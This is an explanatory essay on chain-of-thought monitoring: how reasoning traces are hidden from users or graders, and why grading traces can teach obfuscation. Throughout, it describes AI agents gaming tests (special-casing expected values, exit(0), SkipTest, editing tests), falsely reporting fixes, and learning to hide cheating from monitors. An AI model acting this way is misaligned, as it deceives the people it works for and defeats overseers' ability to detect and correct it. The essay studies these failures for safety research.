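# Separating an AI model's hidden reasoning from its user-facing output

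## What is hidden reasoning, and what can it be separated from?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning in ordinary text before it answers. Researchers usually call this text a chain of thought; here it is called the reasoning trace, or just the trace. Everything else the model produces is its output, including the reply a user reads, the commands the model runs and the files it edits. Users of commercial models seldom see the trace in full, but developers do, and they read it (or have another model read it) to catch misbehaviour that would be hard to spot in the output alone.

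Training can spoil this. A model can learn to keep incriminating remarks out of its trace while it carries on misbehaving, as OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported, and so developers have looked for ways to shield the trace: from the people who use the model, from whatever scores it in training, or from the part of the system that writes the answer. "Hidden" is a natural word for all of these, which is one reason people run them together. (Some researchers also speak of hidden reasoning when they mean computation inside the network that never becomes text. That is a different subject.)

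The following fictional example recurs throughout. A coding agent is a model that can read files, edit them and run programs. A customer gives the agent a repository in which a function that calculates delivery charges fails three tests, and asks it to make the tests pass. After some failed repairs, the agent writes in its trace: "The real bug is hard to find. The tests only use three orders, so I'll return the expected charge for each of those." It edits the function to do that, and the tests pass. Its closing message reads: "I found and fixed a rounding error in the delivery calculation." The setting matches the one OpenAI described, in which an agent receives a partly written repository, is told to make every unit test pass, and alternates between writing in its trace and taking actions such as viewing or editing a file.

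### How a model writes a trace and learns from a score

A model writes its reasoning trace and its answer as one stream of text. The training template in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) asks the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use labelled channels instead. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists an "analysis" channel for the trace, a "commentary" channel for calls to tools and a "final" channel for answers to the user. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that only the markers are special, and that the model writes the same kind of text between them as anywhere else. To hide the trace, a provider's software only has to leave out the text marked as reasoning.

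The trace is also part of how the model reasons. In a transformer, the network design beneath nearly all current language models, information passes upward through a fixed number of layers for each token (a word or part of one) that the model writes. The model can carry a late layer's result back to an early layer only by writing it down and reading it again. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude that any long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the trace, which serves as working memory. They distinguish this necessity on hard tasks from propensity, since a model may also write out its reasoning on easier tasks without needing to. The coding agent's admission is probably a case of propensity, because returning three fixed numbers takes hardly any reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that later incentives could override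 such a habit.

Those incentives come from reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, something scores each attempt, and an update shifts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. R1-Zero, the earlier of the two main reasoning models in DeepSeek's account, made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm turned each attempt's score into an "advantage" relative to the group:

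advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25, a passing attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and a failing one has about −0.6. The update makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely, and it applies to the whole text of each attempt, including the trace. Two further terms in DeepSeek's formula limit the size of each change and keep the model close to an earlier copy of itself, but neither treats the trace differently from the answer. So if the coding agent passes by special-casing the tests, training reinforces the special-casing, the false closing message and the frank sentence in the trace together, because the attempt receives a single score that doesn't distinguish between them.

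Korbak and colleagues compare a reasoning trace that nobody supervises directly to the activations inside the network, because training shapes both only through their contribution to a well-scored answer. The trace can therefore contain things that would lower the score if they appeared in the output. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes such a trace as a private space where the model can think what it likes without punishment, but adds that training still favors the traces most useful for reaching a high score.

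### Graders, monitors and obfuscation

A grader is whatever produces the score. It may be a program, such as the one that runs the delivery tests, or another model. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes model graders as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that feed into the reward. A monitor also reads transcripts, but it does so to detect misbehaviour, and its verdict does not become a reward. A person can be a monitor, but Korbak and colleagues have in mind an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags suspicious cases, which a developer can then block, replace with a safer action or examine more closely.

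A monitor and a grader differ in how developers use their verdicts. OpenAI built a monitor by giving GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, only a simple prompt. The same model with the same prompt becomes a grader if a developer subtracts its verdict from the reward.

In the example, a monitor that reads "I'll return the expected charge for each of those" raises an alarm, and somebody looks at the function. A grader that reads the same sentence lowers the attempt's score. Training can then recover the lost score by getting the agent either to stop special-casing or to stop writing about it. The second outcome is obfuscation, a change in the trace that hides a behaviour from the monitor while the behaviour continues. The agent need not intend to deceive, because obfuscation can arise simply from higher scores for attempts whose traces don't mention the special-casing. *A Concrete Roadmap towards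 Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) considers stranger forms of obfuscation than omission: traces that drift into a private vocabulary, traces that carry a second meaning in details such as the choice between synonyms, and traces built on concepts too foreign for a human reader to follow. The coding agent would not need any of these, since it could hide the special-casing by writing "Let me look at the tests again" instead.

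A reasoning trace can be plain or obfuscated whether or not the provider shows it to customers.

### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the trace. OpenAI defines it a little more widely, as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, and calls it two-sided because it depends on both the monitor and the agent. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds that the monitor must beat a baseline on cases held back for the test. This is sensible because, if nine attempts in ten are honest, a monitor that always answers "honest" is right nine times in ten without detecting any of the dishonest attempts.

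*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) notes that the experimenter chooses the property. A trace that reveals one thing may conceal another. The coding agent's trace makes the special-casing obvious but contains no hint that the closing message will be false. To discover that, a monitor would have to read the message as well.

A trace is faithful if it reports the true cause of the answer. Li and colleagues call a step in the trace faithful when it reflects the internal computation that produces the output. This requires that the network's activations encode the step's content and that this encoding contributes causally to the output. Researchers cannot observe this directly by reading the trace, so they often test it through behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses different tests for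 faithfulness and monitorability. In the faithfulness test, a predictor sees a model's answer and trace on one input and guesses its answer on a similar, altered input. The score is how much the trace improves the guess. In the monitorability test, the experimenters make a change that alters the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the trace must detect the change's influence.

A trace can be unfaithful and still easy to monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that 2×2=4 and skips that step when it writes out a long multiplication. The trace is incomplete, but any monitor that has also learned that 2×2=4 can follow it. Similarly, a comment in the test file, more than the difficulty of the bug, may have prompted the coding agent's special-casing. The trace would then misreport the agent's reason,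 but the monitor would still catch the special-casing.

A monitor can also fail to understand an accurate trace. If the agent had written "fixture lookup, as before", a phrase it had come to use for this trick, the trace might have been accurate, but the monitor would have passed over it. Guan and colleagues call this a failure of legibility, as opposed to a failure of faithfulness, where the relevant information is missing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly distinguishes legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the trace, from coverage, roughly whether the trace contains what the reader needs.

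On most accounts, a monitor does not need a completely faithful trace. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends treating the trace more as a scratchpad the model uses than as a narrative about its reasoning. Under METR's strict standard, one false remark or small omission makes a whole trace unfaithful. Its relaxed standard accepts a trace that shows every major step, even if the model misdescribes where an idea came from. Schulz goes further, arguing that a monitor need only ensure that the model cannot reason its way to a dangerous act unnoticed, and that irrelevant remarks in the trace do no harm. That seems right if the aim is to catch the coding agent cheating, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted to know why the agent cheated.

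Researchers don't all use "unfaithful" in the same way. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, use it for a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its output. By that definition, the coding agent's trace is faithful when compared with the edited function but unfaithful when compared with the closing message. In the sense used here, the trace may be wholly faithful even though the message is false.

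### Keeping the trace from users, from graders, or in separate weights

A provider can hide the trace from users by withholding it or by showing them a summary instead, usually written by another model. Li and colleagues treat visibility as a matter of disclosure only, so a visible trace isn't necessarily accurate, complete or useful. They also warn that summarizing the raw trace, and then turning the summary into the explanation users see, can each remove information that a monitor needs or add distortions.

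"User" is ambiguous because it can mean whoever runs the model or the end user. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives whoever runs the model access to the raw trace for analysis and safety research, but tells them not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal instructions the operator meant to keep private.

When the provider hides the coding agent's trace, the customer sees only the edited function and the false message. The customer can still find the three fixed charges by reading the code, but not by relying on the message. Hiding the trace doesn't change the agent, and the provider's monitor still reads the admission, though nobody does if there is no monitor.

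During training, developers can keep the trace from some graders and not others. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags, but not the content of the reasoning. For its successor, R1, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the trace that were in the intended language. One reward model scored the entire response, including the trace, for harmlessness, while another scored only the final summary for helpfulness.

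In the coding example, this kind of separation does not discourage special-casing, which the test runner rewards in full. But because no grader penalizes the agent for admitting to special-casing in its trace, the admission is more likely to remain there for a monitor to read. Rewards on the output may still alter the trace indirectly, an effect researchers call feedback spillover.

The last option is to have different weights write the trace and the output, which one network ordinarily writes together. In a Mind/Face split, one model (the Mind) writes the trace, and a second (the Face) reads it and writes the output. The Mind would write that it intends to return the expected charges, and the Face would edit the function and write the message. If a grader favours reassuring messages, the developer can apply that reward to the Face alone, so that the Mind isn't trained to reassure. This wouldn't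 improve the function, and the message might be just as false. Separate weights also don't by themselves determine which rewards reach the Mind. In the version Schulz describes, rewards for the quality of the answer train both networks.

Each arrangement can exist without the others. R1-Zero withholds its trace from graders, except for a check on tags, but anyone who runs the model can read the trace, and a single set of weights writes both the trace and the answer. A provider could instead withhold the trace from customers but let a grader read it during training. Customers could not distinguish this product from one whose trace had never been graded. A developer could also build a separate Mind and Face, publish the Mind's traces, and let a grader score them for tone. That training could teach the coding agent's Mind to leave out its admission, even though a different network writes to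 the customer.

In practice, the choices affect one another. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show traces to users, because visible traces may create legal and reputational pressure to train them to look safe. Withholding the trace relieves some of that pressure, but it does not commit the provider to any policy on its graders.

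## Why keep reasoning away from users and graders?

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its o1 reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Users saw a model-written summary of the reasoning but never the trace itself. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) explains why. OpenAI wanted to keep the option of monitoring the trace. If the trace was faithful and legible, OpenAI could use it to follow the model's thinking and, in future, to look for signs that the model was manipulating a user. This required the model to be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so OpenAI said it could not train the trace to comply with its policies or to please users. It also did not want to show users an unaligned trace directly. Other factors it considered included user experience and competitive advantage.

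OpenAI did not say what it meant by competitive advantage. On the day of the release, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024) that he took it to mean OpenAI wanted to stop others from training their models on reasoning work it had invested in, known as distillation. He was also unhappy that customers paid for reasoning they could not read. OpenAI conceded that its decision had disadvantages and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

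The need for monitoring alone is a reason to keep the trace from graders but not from users, since OpenAI's monitor can read a trace equally well when users can see it too. But OpenAI is also unwilling to show users unaligned text, so if the trace has to stay untrained for monitoring, it has to be hidden from users as well. Competitive advantage is a reason to hide the trace from users, some of whom may be rivals, and doesn't apply to graders.

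Even then, o1's trace was probably not wholly unaltered. In the safety section of the same announcement, OpenAI describes "integrating our policies for model behavior into the chain of thought" as an effective way to teach a model human values. It had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and the model gave safe replies to 93% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, against 71% for the older GPT-4o. This is consistent with the promise not to train policy compliance onto the trace if OpenAI taught the model to reason about the rules without penalizing traces that broke them. But this training still shapes what the trace contains, and OpenAI researchers wrote six months later that its effect on monitorability was unclear.

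### Monitoring a coding agent

In 2024, the claim that training would spoil a reasoning trace was still a prediction. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested it at OpenAI and published the results in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They say they were the first to demonstrate obfuscation experimentally.

They began with monitoring alone. OpenAI was training a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini, its most advanced at the time, on coding tasks in which the agent had to make a repository's tests pass. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the attempts while training went on and looked for cheating. The agent discovered two tricks that worked in nearly every task. It could call `exit(0)`, which exploited a bug to leave the environment before all the tests had run, or it could raise an exception called `SkipTest`, which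 made the testing software skip them. Once the researchers knew of these tricks, a simple text search could find them, and this gave them a count against which to check the monitor. They compared GPT-4o with and without access to the trace:

| What the monitor read | `exit(0)` caught | `SkipTest` caught | Both tricks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and final outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
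| Trace, actions and final outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of the monitor's alarms that the text search confirmed. The slightly lower figure for the monitor with the trace means little, because the monitors were meant to flag any kind of cheating and the search could detect only these two. A correct alarm about any other kind therefore counted as a mistake.

People would have found both tricks soon enough without a monitor. The researchers found `exit(0)` at the same time as GPT-4o, but GPT-4o found `SkipTest` first. The monitor was probably more useful for cheats that worked on only one task. In one, the agent wrote code that read the test file as it ran and extracted the value it was supposed to return. This is a more elaborate version of what the delivery agent does with its three orders. In another, the agent found a compiled copy of the reference solution, left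 in the task by mistake, and decompiled it. Baker and colleagues say they came across few cheats the monitor had missed, but they had not searched systematically, so the 95% applies only to the two known tricks.

Although GPT-4o was only a monitor here, it may still have influenced the training slightly. The researchers used its alarms to decide which faulty tasks to repair, so they left in place any faults that the agent exploited without saying so. Over time this could favor silent cheating, though they found no evidence that it had.

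### Turning the monitor into a grader

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced agent on similar tasks and made cheating easy to measure. The agent was able to edit the tests but was told not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the finished code passed every test but failed at least one once the researchers undid the agent's changes to the tests. The delivery agent would not have been counted, because it left the tests alone and special-cased the function. The researchers acknowledge this gap, but found on inspection that editing the tests was the cheat agents learned most easily. This time GPT-4o read only the trace, so that any change in how well it detected cheating would come from the trace.

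When the reward depended only on the tests, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, and it described the cheating openly in its reasoning traces. By the halfway point, the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then trained another agent whose attempts had to pass the tests without setting off the monitor. This agent solved more tasks honestly than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at what Baker and colleagues call a significant rate (they show it in graphs but give no figure), and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

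OpenAI published a sample from each agent. The agent trained on tests alone writes that it can define a function that skips all the tests, and then defines it. The penalized agent spends several paragraphs on whether a counter goes up at the wrong moment. It ends by proposing to correct the code, "or test adapted to behavior", and then replaces the test's only check with a statement that does nothing. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, one reader at first suspected that this reasoning contained a secret code, partly because of the odd word "depurate". After rereading it, the reader thought the search for the bug made sense and the agent had just put its decision to cheat into a few vague words at the end.

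Another participant had suggested to that reader that the cheat was simple enough to need no reasoning. Baker and colleagues similarly concede that the agent could get away with such a crude cheat only because the monitor was not inspecting its actions. A monitor that read the edited test would have detected that the check was gone. The penalty therefore destroyed the trace's own contribution to monitoring, which had been 35 percentage points in the run with the more advanced model. A complicated cheat would probably be harder to hide, since the agent might have to work out the steps in writing. The researchers expect this protection to weaken as models learn to do more without a written trace.

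They also compared the penalty with leaving training alone and using the monitor afterwards to reject suspicious attempts, letting the agent try each task up to 32 times. By the middle of training, the unpenalized agent cheated so often and so openly that it frequently failed to produce any attempt that passed the monitor. The penalized agent always produced at least one that did. Early in training, it also produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized agent without cheating more. But about a quarter of the way through, cheating rose quickly among its accepted solutions, while it stayed low among the unpenalized agent's.

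A developer who stopped before that point would have had a better agent that was no less safe, but it is hard to know when to stop. The researchers could see the change because they had built tasks in which they could count cheating without relying on the trace. On ordinary tasks a developer may have no such count, and the alarms stop whether the agent has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. This is the paper's best argument for keeping graders away from traces. Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", for instance by deploying a model that is slightly weaker or costs more to run.

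OpenAI advised other developers against strong supervision of the reasoning trace, recommended extreme caution with light supervision, and hoped that someone would find a way to train traces without encouraging obfuscation. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report progress in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. In several environments, their training objective prevented obfuscation even when they trained the model against a monitor. They also found that obfuscation can arise with no pressure on the trace. If both results hold for the most advanced models, developers can keep traces readable without a ban on grading them, and a ban alone doesn't guarantee readability. A ban is still a sensible precaution for a developer without a tested alternative.

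### From a visible trace to a trained one

These experiments concern graders, and a user who reads a trace does not change the model. To get from them to a case for hiding traces from users one needs a further argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A trace that nobody has trained to look acceptable will sometimes contain things the developer does not want users to read.
2. If users can read the trace, such passages will break the developer's content rules, embarrass it or expose it to legal claims.
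3. The developer can make them rarer by training the trace to look acceptable, and will be tempted to do so.
4. Such training also teaches the model to leave out signs of misbehaviour, while some of the misbehaviour continues.
5. Therefore, showing traces to users is likely to make them less useful for monitoring.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the first part of this argument with a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model may write some of the information in its trace before deciding to refuse, and the refusal does little good if the user can read the trace. The delivery agent's trace could embarrass the company that sells the product. A customer who reads "I'll return the expected charge for each of those" learns that the product is cheating and will probably complain to the company.

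The evidence that training for appearance causes obfuscation is weaker than it may seem. In the OpenAI experiment, the grader penalized signs of cheating on tests, which were exactly what the monitor was looking for. A company that tidied its traces for display might instead penalize dangerous recipes or insults, and a model that learned not to write recipes in its trace would not obviously learn to hide that it was rigging a test. Baker and colleagues say only that harmful intentions "may become obfuscated" under such training. The inference is safer when the text users would object to is also the text a monitor looks for. The delivery agent's admission is an example, because training to reduce customer complaints would penalize the same words that a monitor must detect.

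Developers can also give users presentable text without training the trace itself to be presentable. OpenAI suggests using a separate model as a "summarizer or sanitizer" to write a policy-compliant version for users, while the original stays unrestricted for monitoring. For the delivery agent, such a model might write "The agent tried several repairs and then changed the delivery function." The customer would learn little from this, but the agent's admission would remain in the trace.

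A summary does not insulate the trace completely. Developers often ask users which of two responses they prefer and train on the choices. Baker and colleagues point out that if users have seen summaries of the traces, and the summaries affect their choices, those choices put some pressure on the traces as well. A developer could avoid this by collecting preferences only from people who have seen the output alone. (Whether training on the output can itself alter the trace is a separate problem, which would remain.)

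### Showing traces without training on them

A company can show users a model's reasoning traces without training on them. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argues that traces become unfaithful when training discourages the model from revealing its reasoning, but that "those incentives do have to be there". Showing users the traces doesn't by itself create that incentive. In the discussion that followed the post, nostalgebraist called hiding o1's traces a step in a bad direction, and a commenter dismissed OpenAI's justification as a non sequitur, because the company could show users the traces without training on their judgements of them.

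This criticism is not quite fair to what OpenAI wrote. OpenAI never claimed that showing a trace would force it to train one. It said that it would not train the trace and did not want to show an unaligned one, so the trace had to stay hidden. But OpenAI gave no reason for not wanting to show an unaligned trace, and it did not explain why it couldn't show the trace with a warning or with the worst passages removed.

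The objection is a good one against the argument from display, however, because that argument assumes the developer will give in to temptation. The natural reply is that many developers would, and that hiding the trace removes the temptation. nostalgebraist partly granted this, suggesting that OpenAI might be organizationally incapable of showing users anything without first making it look nice and safe. In that case, the traces could get worse even if user reactions were never used in training, because the company could train them once, in advance, on its own guess about what users like.

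Korbak and colleagues had the same worry in July 2025, so they did not recommend that developers show users their models' reasoning traces, although they saw that users who could read the traces could report problems. The group includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who are well placed to know how such companies behave, but their worry is a judgement about what may happen, and no documented case supports it. DeepSeek is a partial example, since users can read R1's traces and the company scored those traces for harmlessness during training. It is unclear whether the company did so because users could read them.

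Korbak and colleagues also describe an indirect way that showing traces can affect training. If the people who rate a model's outputs can see its traces, the traces may influence their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings then carries that influence into later training, even if the traces are not part of its input. So a company that wants to show its traces without training on the reactions must keep them from its graders and also control what its raters see.

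Hiding a trace removes only the temptation that comes from displaying it, so this argument for hiding assumes that a company that could not resist training a visible trace will leave a hidden one alone. Shorter traces still take less compute to produce, and penalizing bad thoughts still makes an agent look better on the measures a developer can easily check, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. Some reasons for training a hidden trace may even be good. Korbak and colleagues allow that a developer might justifiably accept slightly less monitorable traces if supervising them made the model much better aligned. A company can also grade traces by accident, as OpenAI did in the case that Redwood Research reviewed.

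The defence also requires someone inside the company to read the traces. In 2024, nostalgebraist doubted that anyone would, since users could not and OpenAI was unlikely to have teams of people doing it at scale. Automated monitoring has since partly resolved this concern. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues called it standard practice for AI laboratories to monitor the traces of the models they deploy, citing published accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic.

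A company could instead leave its traces ungraded and still show them to users, with a few exceptions. One participant in *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* hoped to make this the industry standard. If a company would stick to this policy, hiding the traces would do little for monitoring. Hiding them helps a company that doesn't trust its own future decisions, and it would help more if the company also bound itself not to grade them.

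### The safety motive and the commercial one

A company could have either safety or commercial reasons to hide a model's raw reasoning trace and show a summary instead. Baker and colleagues say that showing only summaries probably makes a model harder to distill, though they say their main concern is obfuscation. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's traces is therefore not enough to establish its motive. Better evidence comes from cases where the two motives would lead a company to act differently.

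Grading is one such case, because hiding traces from graders does not prevent distillation, and grading them might make a model cheaper or more capable. OpenAI published an experiment in which grading the trace improved the agent at first, but still advised developers against it. Following that advice means giving up something of commercial value, for OpenAI as well as for other developers, which suggests that OpenAI's concern for monitoring was sincere.

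Anyone who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models can read their raw reasoning traces, so OpenAI's advice not to show those traces to end users protects no secret. This suggests that OpenAI's unwillingness to display unaligned text was not just an excuse for keeping its methods secret, although a company may worry about harmful text as much for its reputation as for safety.

The threat of distillation explains better than monitoring why OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning. OpenAI could have monitored the traces while also giving outside researchers the raw text, or showing users a lightly sanitized version that followed it closely. Hiding the traces also lost OpenAI some business. One participant in the LessWrong discussion describes switching from o3-mini to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a task at work, because Claude's visible trace had made it obvious that the model needed more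 room to reason. OpenAI presumably expected to gain more than it lost by keeping the traces private, and it did name competitive advantage among its reasons.

On balance, the safety case for keeping graders away from traces is strong and doesn't depend on commercial interests. The safety case for keeping users away is weaker because it depends on a forecast of how companies would react to embarrassment, and competitive advantage was probably a major reason for hiding traces from users in 2024. Commercial interest also makes that forecast plausible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites both Baker and Korbak in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). It warns that "technical and commercial pressures" could stop traces from revealing a model's reasoning, and recommends that developers measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and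 deploy a model.

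## How do deployed systems hide reasoning, and who does it?

When the customer in the delivery example submits the repository, the provider's server passes it to the reasoning model along with the provider's instructions. The model writes some of its trace between the markers for reasoning, calls a tool to edit a file or run the tests, reads the result and writes more of the trace. It may do this dozens of times before it writes its final message. Software on the server uses the markers to sort the text. It carries out the tool calls, sends the final message to the customer and holds back the trace.

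A monitor may read the trace at this stage. Korbak and colleagues propose that monitors block suspicious actions, but a monitor can do this only if it finishes before the action takes effect. If it reads "I'll return the expected charge for each of those" after the agent has edited the function and replied, it can only flag the trace for a person to review. Not every deployment has a monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company's monitoring covers "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment in which the model uses tools. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It concluded that it could not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone.

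Another model, the summarizer, turns the trace into a summary that the customer is allowed to read. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, the summary of o1's reasoning appeared as a series of short steps. When one user asked o1 how many words its reply would contain, the model reasoned for ten seconds and displayed five steps before it answered.

Customers who reached the first o1 models through the API, the interface by which their own software sends requests, did not get even a summary. They still paid for the trace, because OpenAI billed its tokens as output. The tokens also counted towards the limit on the length of a response. According to Willison, OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 tokens for reasoning, and o1-preview could write at most 32,768 in all. A customer who took the advice had fewer than 8,000 tokens left for an answer, and might pay for more than four times as much text as they could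 read. (Some providers also give the customer's software an encrypted copy of the trace to send back with the next request.)

### What the summarizer keeps and removes

A summary can be quite specific. Willison quotes one from o1's work on a crossword that describes a conflict between the first letters of two entries and a possible fix, replacing "LIES" with "CONS". The summarizer kept these details and wrote them in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake the summary for the trace itself.

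The summarizer also has to remove whatever the provider does not want to display. OpenAI reported that 0.06% of o1's summaries contained inappropriate content. It gave no matching figure for the reasoning traces, so it is impossible to tell how much the summarizer removed.

Nor does a test for inappropriate content show whether evidence of misbehaviour survives. Suppose the summarizer reads the delivery agent's admission and writes: "I adjusted the function to match the expected charges." This contains nothing dangerous or offensive, and it is even true in a way, but few customers would gather from it that the function now works for three orders only. A provider that wanted its summaries to preserve such admissions would have to test for that separately. (How accurate summaries are in practice is a further question.)

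### Why the summarizer has its own weights

A provider could train the reasoning model itself to write traces fit for customers, without using a summarizer, but the model might then learn to leave out admissions as well as insults. The provider can instead train a separate model to rewrite the traces and omit insults, dangerous recipes and confidential instructions. However much the provider trains this second model, the reasoning model's weights don't change.

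A developer can change the reasoning model without building a new summarizer. When OpenAI released the full version of o1, it kept the summarizer it already used for o1-preview and o1-mini, and referred back to the tests it had run on that summarizer at the earlier launch. Reusing a summarizer is convenient, but the earlier tests are somewhat weaker evidence about the new product, because what a summarizer lets through depends partly on the traces it is given, and a more capable reasoning model may write things that its predecessor never wrote.

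A summarizer only adds an account of work that the reasoning model has already done, whereas the Face in a Mind/Face split would edit the delivery function and write the closing message. With a summarizer, the reasoning model still writes the closing message, so a reward for reassuring closing messages also trains the weights that write the trace. The summarizer removes one reason for making traces presentable but does not change the pressure from rewards on the output.

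The summarizer doesn't keep graders from seeing the trace. It runs when a customer makes a request, whereas reinforcement learning happens earlier, on practice tasks, and the training software controls what each grader receives. The program that runs the delivery tests needs only the edited files. A model that grades the closing message needs that message and probably the customer's request. If the training software sends that model the whole transcript, it sees the trace too, even if the finished product hides the trace from customers.

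To prevent this, a developer has to remove the reasoning trace from the input of every grader model in every set of training tasks. Missing even one grader puts some training pressure on the trace, and Redwood Research reviewed a case in which OpenAI had missed some graders.

Grading the summary instead of the trace would not solve the problem, because the score would still train the reasoning model. If the grader penalized any mention of special-casing, the delivery agent would score higher when its trace did not mention it, because the summarizer would then have none to report.

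### How developers changed what users see

OpenAI's September 2024 approach of showing users summaries of a model's reasoning did not immediately become general practice. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it let users read the whole trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a post written when OpenAI's o3 was new, says this feature was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to reveal more of their own models' reasoning. Some users found that the trace helped them check how R1 had reached its conclusions.

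OpenAI made its summaries fuller in early 2025, soon after R1 appeared, but kept the raw traces hidden. The timing suggests a response to DeepSeek, though it doesn't prove one. Anthropic was showing users full traces at the time, and the post praised its policy as the most transparent. But later in 2025 Anthropic switched to summaries, as did Google, which had also shown users its Gemini models' thinking. So competition from DeepSeek did not lead these companies to keep full traces visible, even though users liked them.

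The post also mentions that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to make R1. If the accusation is right, hiding o1's traces did not stop distillation, which is possible from answers alone. Hiding the traces may still have made distillation less effective.

OpenAI cannot hide the reasoning trace of gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025, because anyone who downloads them can run the model themselves and print everything it writes. OpenAI advises against showing raw traces to end users but cannot enforce this, and operators who want to display summaries have to supply a summarizer.

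OpenAI has since become more protective of the reasoning of models it runs itself. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from the time of the GPT-6.2 models in late 2026, says that users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the model's interactions with tools. It calls the raw trace "protected reasoning". A customer of the delivery agent would therefore see that the agent had edited the function and rerun the tests. The customer could also open the file and find the three fixed charges, but would not see the sentence in which the agent explained them.

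OpenAI mentioned competitive advantage as a reason in 2024, and it now also presents distillation as a danger to the public. A developer who trains a model on the reasoning traces of a more capable one may reproduce its skill at, for example, finding software weaknesses, without reproducing its refusals to help with attacks. Even traces from harmless coding work could pass on skills useful for attacks, and they may contain information that the final answers omit.

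This is a better safety argument for hiding traces from users than the one about embarrassment, because it does not depend on predicting how a company would react to complaints. But a company with purely commercial motives would also be glad to make this argument, and the argument gives no reason to keep graders from seeing traces.

### What developers say about graders

OpenAI published its most explicit position on this point, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. It proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi lists "Prevent training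 on chain-of-thought" among the proposal's technical safeguards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that in practice, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade monitors that read the reasoning.

OpenAI presents this as an initial guideline that it expects to revise, and it describes full safety cases as a goal. It is therefore setting a standard for training, not reporting that all of its training already meets that standard. The guideline applies only to reinforcement learning. Monitors may still read reasoning traces, and the guidelines do not specify what a company shows its customers.

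The table sets OpenAI's changing position beside DeepSeek's practice with R1.

| System | What users see | Position on grading traces |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview (2024) | In ChatGPT, a summary by a separate model; through the API, the answer only | No training of traces to follow policy or please users |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | The whole trace | Graders scored traces for harmlessness and for keeping to one language |
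| OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | The whole trace, for whoever runs the model; OpenAI advises against showing it to end users | OpenAI's general advice that year was to avoid strong supervision of traces |
| OpenAI's own services (late 2026) | Answers, summaries and tool interactions | Automated graders should not see traces during reinforcement learning |

OpenAI's 2026 rule is stricter than its 2024 statement and easier to check. In 2024 the company ruled out only two purposes, policy compliance and pleasing users. A grader that read the whole transcript to judge whether the code was correct would have broken neither promise, but it might have marked the delivery agent down for admitting that it had special-cased the tests. The 2026 rule limits what the grader can read, whatever the grader's purpose. An engineer can inspect the text that the training software sends to a grader, but can't easily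 establish that a grader ignored a trace it had read.

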